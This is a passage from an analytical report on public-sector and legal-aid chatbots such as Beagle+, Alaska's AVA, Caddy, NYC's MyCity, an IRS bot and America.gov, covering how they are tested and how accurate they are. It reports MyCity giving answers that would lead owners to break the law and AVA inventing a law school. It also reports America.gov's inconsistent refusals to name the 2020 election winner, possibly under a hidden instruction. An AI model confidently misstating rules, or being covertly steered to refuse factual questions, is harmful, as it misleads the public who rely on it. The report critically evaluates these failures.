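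There appears to be no newer accuracy figure. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), published in July, repeats LITRG's results from May. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, still calls the service experimental and does not mention the disputed tax answers. It describes three introductory screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources. GDS's next priority was to help people, especially those with little experience of AI, ask their first question.

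In the longer term, GDS wants to transfer people to a department's support staff when an answer depends on their personal records. It is also exploring whether the service could carry out simple transactions. Mistakes would then matter more, because the system could act on a wrong conclusion before the user had opened the links.

The plan to extend the service to the GOV.UK website has become less definite. In December 2025 GDS intended to make it widely available there, and in March 2026 it expected to start testing how to do so later in the year. By May, GDS said only that it planned to explore this "in the future", and its August post gives no date. For now, people need a smartphone and a government login to use the service.

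## Legal self-help assistants in British Columbia and Alaska

Two organisations that help people without a lawyer have tried correcting individual answers by hand, which GDS cannot do for GOV.UK Chat because its collection is too large. Their own collections are small enough for their staff to write and check. People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia, runs Beagle+, a chatbot for everyday legal problems. The Alaska Court System runs the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which covers only probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property.

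### What Beagle+ answers from

Beagle+ draws on People's Law School's two websites, one of which, Dial-A-Law, introduces the law in more than 190 topic areas. According to the school's *Beagle+*, staff write and maintain the pages, and volunteer lawyers review them for legal accuracy. A vector database holds a copy of the pages for semantic search. The Cyberjustice Laboratory, a Canadian research group, reports in *AI as a Gateway to Justice* that this copy is updated daily, so a correction should reach the chatbot by the next day. Someone still has to notice that the law has changed and edit the page.

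The instructions tell the model to use the school's content and to say so when none of it is relevant. *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (People's Law School, 2025) describes GPT-4 as "much more disciplined" than the earlier model about staying within that content. A later version of the instructions also told the model to link to the content inside its answer and to write for an eighth-grade reader (about age 13).

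### Forty-two hard questions

Before the launch in February 2024, the school tested Beagle+ on 42 questions that real people had asked, leaving out easy ones. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) divides them into five groups:

- 8 high-risk questions that the websites answer very well
- 8 that the websites do not answer at all
- 9 that the websites do not answer, although they cover the topic
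- 5 that require up-to-date knowledge of the law
- 12 from recent conversations with an older version of the chatbot

At least 17 of the 42 questions therefore had no answer in the collection. This makes the test more realistic than CitizenQuery-UK, which was not designed to include such questions.

The school's lawyers wrote down what an ideal response would contain, and three of them assessed the chatbot's responses. A response was safe if it was accurate on points that affect someone's rights or the steps they might take. Getting the name of an agency slightly wrong did not make it unsafe. The lawyers also rated how valuable each response was, considering its tone and whether it helped the person take a next step. The school published results for seven versions from September to November 2023:

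| Model and instructions | Text retrieved | Safe | Very valuable | Not valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first version | 10 chunks | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4, first version | 3 whole pages | 37 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, second version | 5 chunks | 35 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4, second version | 5 chunks | 41 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4, second version, less randomness | 5 chunks | 39 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-4, third version | 5 chunks | 40 | 10 | 6 |
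| GPT-4 Turbo, third version | 5 chunks | 41 | 25 | 3 |

The clearest comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with the second version of the instructions, because the other listed settings were the same. Switching to GPT-4 cut the number of unsafe answers from seven to one. All seven versions of the assistant used retrieval, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval.

The third version introduced the links and the simpler language. With GPT-4, the number of very valuable answers rose from 1 to 10, while the number of safe answers went from 41 to 40. A difference of one or two answers means little in a test this small. Requiring links may have made the answers more useful, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate.

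The second rating matters because an assistant that declined all 42 questions would presumably be safe every time. The published totals do not separate questions the websites cover from those not covered, so they do not show how often Beagle+ replied that it had no answer.

The school has also published a simpler history, in which accuracy rose from 70% in April 2023 to 80% in October, 90% in December and 99% at launch. These figures do not match the table, where GPT-4 already gave safe answers to 41 of 42 questions (98%) in late October. A score of 99% is also impossible on a single run of 42 questions. The school ran dozens of versions and may have defined accuracy differently, but it does not explain the mismatch.

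### Reading every conversation

After the launch, the school's lawyers read every conversation and judged 99% of them legally accurate. They were assessing their own organisation's chatbot, and the public's questions were probably easier on average than the 42 in the test. Reviewers also see only what the user typed, so a conversation can look accurate but mislead a tenant who left out a fact that changes the answer.

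Reading every conversation also let the school act on each error. It reports that it addressed every conversation in the flagged 1%. For about half, staff changed or added to the underlying pages, then entered the same questions again and got excellent responses. For the rest, they changed the instructions. A technical summary, also from the Cyberjustice Laboratory, reports over 5,300 reviewed interactions by February 2025. If each was a conversation, the lawyers had about 50 to address in the first year.

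This was possible because few people used the service. Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a panel discussion, reports more than 15,000 conversations by January 2026, or about 20 a day. GOV.UK Chat received roughly 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks.

Even at that scale, the school has looked for ways to review fewer conversations by hand. In August 2025 its lawyers were still reviewing every conversation, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025), but the school was also trying out software to assess them automatically. By January 2026, according to Citizen Portal, a language model was scoring the conversations and flagging some for people to check, which took about two fifths of one full-time job. A lawyer may therefore never see an error that the model fails to flag.

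The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that the chatbot costs less than $200 a month to run, so staff time is probably the larger expense. Staff spend part of that time changing models. Since its launch, Beagle+ has run on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and now GPT-5.4. About 90% of users who gave a rating found the chatbot helpful after the move to GPT-4.1, compared with 82% overall. But users can't always recognise a legal error, and no safety results have been published for the models after GPT-4 Turbo. Later tests may also be less reliable because the school has published its test questions, and new models may have been trained on them.

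### Used cars and the wrong court

During development, Beagle+ reinforced a common belief in British Columbia that private car sales are always final. Suppose a buyer asks the seller to pay for a new gearbox a week after buying a used car. The seller asks Beagle+ whether the sale was final, and it answers yes. Kandestin explains on the school's website, in *Am I responsible for repairs to the used vehicle I sold privately?*, that the answer depends heavily on the facts. A seller who refuses to pay may face a claim in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ruled against Air Canada.

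The model had probably learned this widespread belief in training. The Cyberjustice Laboratory credits better retrieval and review by lawyers for the improvement, but does not identify which change corrected this answer.

The school reports that reviewers later found Beagle+ sometimes answered questions about court procedure when the conversation did not make clear which level of court was involved. Someone replying to a claim may need a different form in a small claims court than in a higher court, so an answer that is accurate for one can be useless in the other. Adding another page to the collection would not have supplied the missing information, so the school changed the instructions to have Beagle+ ask which court the person means.

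A correction to a page mostly affects questions on that subject, but a new instruction goes into every prompt and can change answers that were already good. Entering the flagged question again shows only that the fix worked for that wording. Staff have to repeat the wider test to find out whether it made other answers worse.

### AVA and the law school that does not exist

The Alaska Court System hoped to give people dealing with a death the kind of help its staff already offer by phone in family cases. The National Center for State Courts, an American non-profit, provided an initial grant, and the legal technology company LawDroid built the chatbot, AVA. The court's legal team turned common questions from its guidance into question-and-answer pairs instead of copying whole web pages, and the developers vetted the material before using it. A pair can keep a rule and its exception together,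 but people have to write and update the pairs. The Cyberjustice Laboratory notes that AVA needs more manual work than Beagle+.

The public version of the Alaska Court System's assistant, AVA, uses only the court's own web pages on probate. In *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the court explains that each answer links to the pages AVA relied on, and tells users to check them. The court has not published a test of whether those pages shaped the answers. AVA does not cover other kinds of case or other states' laws, and the court directs people with such questions to its other self-help pages. AVA also cannot review a will or a completed form.

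A narrow collection did not keep the model from using outside knowledge. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts who worked on AVA, told NBC News about the best-known error (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026). When the team asked where to get legal help, the chatbot suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has no law school. Souza said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used, even though the chatbot was supposed to use only its collection.

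Alaska is the only state without a law school, but the model had probably learned that law schools are a good place to look for help. Magesh and colleagues had warned of this kind of mistake, in which a model applies a common rule despite a local exception. Tom Martin, LawDroid's founder, has worked to confine AVA to the relevant parts of the court's probate documents and keep it from searching the wider web, but a model without web search can still answer from its training data. The team found the error during development, and there is no published figure for how often similar errors remain.

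Early versions of AVA offered condolences. In testing, users said they were tired of hearing how sorry everyone was, so the developers removed most of the condolences.

### From 91 test questions to 16

The team first wrote 91 questions. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast on court administration, staff asked AVA each question, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then made corrections. Jeannie Sato, who directs the court's access-to-justice services, told NBC News that this took too long because people had to review every answer. The team cut the list to 16, choosing some questions that AVA had answered incorrectly, some complicated ones and some basic ones the team expected people to ask often.

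The long list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 89 numbered questions, not 91, and two of them are exact repeats. The podcast's page puts the reduced list at 15 questions, but the version Court Leader posted has 16, as NBC reported.

Cutting the test from 91 questions to 16 made it much less sensitive. An assistant that got 5% of such questions wrong, with independent errors, would pass all 91 less than 1% of the time (0.95^91) but all 16 about 44% of the time (0.95^16). A perfect score on the short list would therefore be weak evidence of a low error rate. The list is better suited to checking whether an old error has returned after a change of model.

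The short list of 16 also leaves out important questions from the long one, including "My husband hits me", a request for a protective order and two requests for AVA to act as the person's lawyer. These test whether the chatbot refers people somewhere better when it cannot help, which may matter more than any answer about probate. Questions about leasing a dead parent's fishing permit, a practical concern in Alaska, are missing too. Neither list contains the question that produced the imaginary law school, at least in the wording Souza gave.

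The court has not published AVA's scores on either list, before or after the corrections. The best evidence that problems remained comes from its officials' comments. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the project needed to be "100% accurate" because someone who acts on wrong or incomplete information could be badly harmed. She added that the court had lowered its goal of reproducing what its staff can do because it was not confident that chatbots could do this.

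AVA went live in January 2026, after a project that took more than fifteen months instead of the planned three. In one setup, 20 questions cost 11 cents to answer, so most of the expense is probably in building, testing and maintenance. Martin expects to check AVA regularly and update its instructions as companies retire old models. The court keeps transcripts of the conversations and may let outside organisations audit them. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, reports that the court also kept cautionary wording for users, even after testing.

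### Caddy, where a supervisor checks first

Citizens Advice, a British charity, instead uses retrieval to draft answers for its advisers. Its assistant, Caddy, does not communicate with the public. A group of the charity's local offices in Greater Manchester developed Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team inside the British government.

An adviser helping a client types a question into the office's chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and AdviserNet, the charity's own reference collection, and drafts a reply with links, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). A supervisor edits, approves or rejects the draft. The adviser sees the reply only after approval, with any comments from the supervisor, and explains it to the client. So two people can catch an error before it reaches the client, and the adviser can ask the client about a missing fact before relying on the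 answer.

*Caddy*, a page from the government team and its partners, gives initial results from a randomised trial that included Caddy. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without changes, and producing, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers used it in over 1,000 calls. Unlike the Beagle+ and AVA tests, the trial measured whether clients' problems were resolved.

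The 80% reflects supervisors' decisions about the drafts, although Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* treats it as the share of correct answers. The two can differ because a supervisor may revise a draft that is accurate but unclear, or approve one that is wrong. The published results do not include an independent check of the approved answers, so they cannot show how many errors the supervisors caught or missed.

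Caddy's 80% and Beagle+'s 99% use different standards, so they don't show which assistant is more accurate. The Beagle+ figure is the share of whole conversations that lawyers judged legally accurate, while the Caddy figure is the share of drafts that were good enough to send unchanged. The choice of standard alone can produce a gap of that size. Of the 42 answers in the last version of the Beagle+ test, 98% were safe, 93% were at least valuable and 60% were very valuable. GDS's 90% for GOV.UK Chat uses another standard, under which an incomplete answer fails.

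The Stanford Legal Design Lab says some of Caddy's drafts were weaker because its two sources did not always cover specialised questions about debt or welfare benefits, and because some advisers' questions were vague or incomplete. Citizens Advice considered adding sources, training advisers to write better questions and having Caddy ask follow-up questions. A larger collection would fill some gaps, but staff would have more material to keep current.

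The supervisors also became a bottleneck. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review. By September 2026, more than 40 local offices were using Caddy. The original design required a supervisor to review every answer, but *Frontline services*, a government page, now says answers are sent for human checks "when needed". The page also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which seems to measure their opinion of the tool and does not show that accuracy has risen from 80%.

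If one draft in five needs revision and supervisors review a random half of all drafts, one draft in ten will reach an adviser unreviewed and in need of revision. Sending the doubtful drafts to supervisors would reduce that share, but only if the software can identify them. The published trial results do not include a test of this.

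## Three United States government chatbots: MyCity, the IRS and America.gov

At first, a supervisor reviewed every draft from Caddy before anyone relied on it. Chatbots that answer the public directly have no such check, and three run by American governments have had different problems. New York City's MyCity bot gave business owners answers that contradicted the city's own rules. A chatbot at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, only displayed prepared replies, so it could not invent anything, but it often failed to recognise what people typed. America.gov, launched in September 2026, answers from federal websites, so its accuracy also depends on what officials publish there and which questions they let it answer.

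### MyCity and the rules it denied

New York launched its bot in October 2023 to help people run businesses. It used Microsoft's AI service, and a press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a technology news outlet, asked it ordinary questions about the city's rules. Three of its answers would have led owners to break the law:

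| Question | The bot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | The city has banned cashless shops and restaurants since 2020. |
| Must landlords accept housing vouchers? | No | City law forbids most landlords to reject tenants because they pay with a voucher. |
| Can an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | Employers may not keep tips, though some may count them towards the minimum wage. |

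The bot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the replies were independent, ten wrong answers in a row suggest that the bot answered this question correctly less than about a quarter of the time.

The rules were public, so the errors did not come from bad law or a false official page. Outsiders never saw the passages the model received, which makes it harder to tell which part of the system failed. The NYC Business pages may have lacked the voucher rule, which belongs to housing and discrimination law. The search may have missed a page about cash. The model may also have misread a correct passage, since a rule that lets some employers count tips towards wages is easy to mistake for permission to take the tips.

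The bot's claim that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash had a further problem. A model cannot determine whether such a rule exists from several passages that are not about cash. GOV.UK Chat reportedly made a similar mistake when it denied that an income limit applied to a parent whose income was close to that limit. Citations do little to prevent this kind of error because there is seldom a passage stating that no rule exists, so the reader usually has nothing useful to check.

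The city's technology office defended the bot as a clearly marked pilot. Its spokesperson noted that the site told people to use it only for business matters and to check its answers against the links provided, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*, but the wrong answers were about business matters. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but kept the bot online, arguing that it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

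The city changed the warning to tell people not to use the responses "as legal or professional advice". That ruled out much of the bot's intended use, which was answering legal questions such as whether a restaurant can refuse cash.

The warning did not correct the answers. *New York City’s AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), an Associated Press report from days later, describes further errors. The bot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could still serve cheese a rat had bitten. Reporters chose these examples, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for a representative set of questions.

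The MyCity chatbot was still running when Mayor Eric Adams left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "unusable" and announced a plan to end it, partly to help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### The IRS's prepared answers

Limiting a chatbot to prewritten text prevents it from inventing answers. The IRS has used such a bot since December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Users click through menus, and in the English version they can also type into a search box. IRS officials told auditors that the bot does not use generative AI, so it cannot hallucinate as MyCity did.

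The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA, is the IRS's watchdog. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports two tests of the bot from March 2025:

- **Menus:** TIGTA followed 206 paths from the opening menu to the closing survey and found 29 responses (14%) that needed improvement. Some contained broken links. One linked to a form without explaining how to complete it.
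- **Typed words:** TIGTA entered 53 keywords, and for 44 of them (83%) the bot did not recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" and "Tax Pro Account" just brought back the opening options. Some terms produced programming code.

TIGTA counted missing or insufficient replies, and none of its examples is a false statement of tax law, so neither figure is comparable to the error rates for the assistants that generate text. The figures also give every path and keyword equal weight, although taxpayers almost certainly use some far more than others. TIGTA does not explain how it chose the keywords.

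The gap between 14% and 83% is still informative, because people who chose from the menus usually reached an adequate reply, while people who used their own words usually did not. The weakest part was therefore matching words to replies, which is what retrieval does in a RAG system. Semantic search could probably connect "debit card" with a prepared reply about payments without a model writing anything, but it would not repair a broken link or add missing instructions to a form.

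Failures are easier to notice when a chatbot uses prepared answers. A taxpayer sent back to the opening menu can see that the bot has not helped, whereas a restaurant owner who reads a fluent but false statement that no rule requires businesses to accept cash has no such warning. Staff can also read every prepared reply before publishing it, and a corrected reply stays corrected until somebody edits it.

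The IRS had no performance measures for the bot. The bot asked users whether the information had been helpful and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. The statistics for the live chat that follows the bot were also unreliable, showing one employee handling 603 conversations at once when the system allowed only three.

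That live chat was supposed to help people the bot could not. TIGTA classified 54% of chats from 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, including 136,838 that the taxpayer abandoned before reaching an employee. Without those, the unresolved share is about 42%. In some of the resolved chats, the employee only referred the person to another part of the IRS. All these figures are approximate, because the records contain about 22,600 more outcomes than chats.

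The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had corrected the broken links and insufficient responses, and had asked its vendor to add typed search to the Spanish version. A federal audit database lists the recommendation from TIGTA (2026) as open, perhaps because the Spanish search was unfinished. The IRS's plans for AI were on hold while the Treasury prepared a new strategy, so a generative replacement did not seem close.

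### America.gov and the official record

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), the service draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's claim to turn "29,000 websites into one". America.gov uses Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok.

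The site advertises "simple answers only from official government sources", and for many questions that is the right restriction. The State Department sets passport fees, for example, so a current official page is the best evidence of what a passport costs. But the government also publishes statements about things it does not decide, such as whether a medicine is safe, and those statements are only as reliable as the evidence behind them.

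Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked America.gov 37 health questions, on autism, vaccines and other subjects. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports both right and wrong answers. Health questions alone cannot give an error rate for a service that covers the whole federal government. But they test the service's promise where it is weakest, because the answers cited agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines.

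One of those agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025. The page had stated that studies showed no link between the two. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) says the new version suggested that vaccines might cause autism. National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) says it added claims that researchers had extensively debunked. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical bodies rejected the change.

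The change did not follow a discovery. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that, as late as August 2026, Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. But by then the president had ordered changes to childhood vaccination, blaming vaccines for a rise in autism.

An assistant that accurately summarised the rewritten page would give an answer that was grounded in its source but incorrect. Updating the collection daily would only make the assistant use the new text sooner. A tester would have to compare the answer with evidence from outside the government to detect the error.

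The CDC also kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", and added an asterisk. A system that stores each passage with its heading could therefore give the model two opposing statements from the same page. Other federal pages might still give the older position, so the answer a parent received could depend on which page the search ranked first.

On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a health summit that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He was talking about AI in general. A chatbot limited to official sources could not give an independent second opinion on his department's vaccine guidance, because it would mostly repeat that guidance.

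### Who won in 2020

The official record can also contradict the people who run the government. On its first day, America.gov gave answers that conflicted with the president's views on the 2020 election, climate change and presidential term limits (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). When asked about widespread fraud in that election, it replied that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome (The Straits Times, 2026, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*).

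By mid-afternoon in Washington, the chatbot had stopped answering when asked who won the 2020 election, according to Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*. But the refusals were inconsistent. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports asking at about 9.15 the next morning and getting the reply "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from the first day.

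The White House did not explain the refusals, saying only in a statement that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the rules that limit the chatbot's replies. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, calls the change censorship, and the headline of Weissert's article blames the White House, but the published evidence does not establish whether anyone altered the chatbot, who did, or what they altered.

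David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered Lotz several innocent explanations. The models may treat the question as borderline political, so that they sometimes answer and sometimes refuse. Gemini and Grok may handle it differently. America.gov may also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so a single chance refusal could reach many people.

These explanations fit the differences between users better than they fit the change over time. Journalists from several outlets got direct answers after the launch, but within hours some were getting refusals. A new instruction, later withdrawn, would explain that change, and stored answers or a gradual rollout could explain why some people still got the old responses. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that probability might be responsible, but that the guardrails could also be steering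 answers towards what the president or the party wanted.

The chatbot's replies do not show whether someone instructed it to avoid political commentary. A model can produce the words "I do not provide political commentary" because of such an instruction, or because it has inferred the limit from a general instruction to discuss government services. On 30 September the chatbot was still contradicting the president on inflation, citing official price data against the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. This makes a blanket ban on embarrassing answers unlikely, but a narrower rule about elections remains possible.

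The refusals to give the 2020 result came from the service's scope, meaning which questions it is set up to answer. Sources were available, since the National Archives publishes that year's electoral votes. A narrow scope is defensible for a chatbot meant to help with passports and benefits, but an error rate for the answers given would not show the effect of narrowing the scope.

When an assistant is restricted to official sources, the public therefore has to trust the model less and the government more. Officials can change its answers by editing a source page or by changing which subjects the assistant may discuss. Anyone can detect an edit by comparing the page with an archived copy, and the edit affects only questions on that subject. Removing an election result from every federal website would take a great many edits, but a single hidden instruction could stop the chatbot from discussing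 the result and would leave no trace in the sources.

The first-day answers show that official sources can also limit a government's influence over its own chatbot. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the answers generally relied on government records, even when those records contradicted the administration. The records came from many agencies over many years, and a collection written by one department would offer less protection against such influence.

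Wrong answers will matter more if America.gov develops as planned. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to help connect their services to the site. From early 2027, people are supposed to be able to complete forms and applications there, including to enrol in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people.

Outsiders could monitor the service by asking it the same questions every day, as Full Fact did with general chatbots, and saving each page it cites. They would need to spread repeats of each question over more than two hours, so that one stored reply did not distort the result. If an answer changed along with the cited page, the page would be the likely cause. If only the answer changed, the cause would more likely be the search, the model or its instructions, and outsiders could not tell which without the operator's records.
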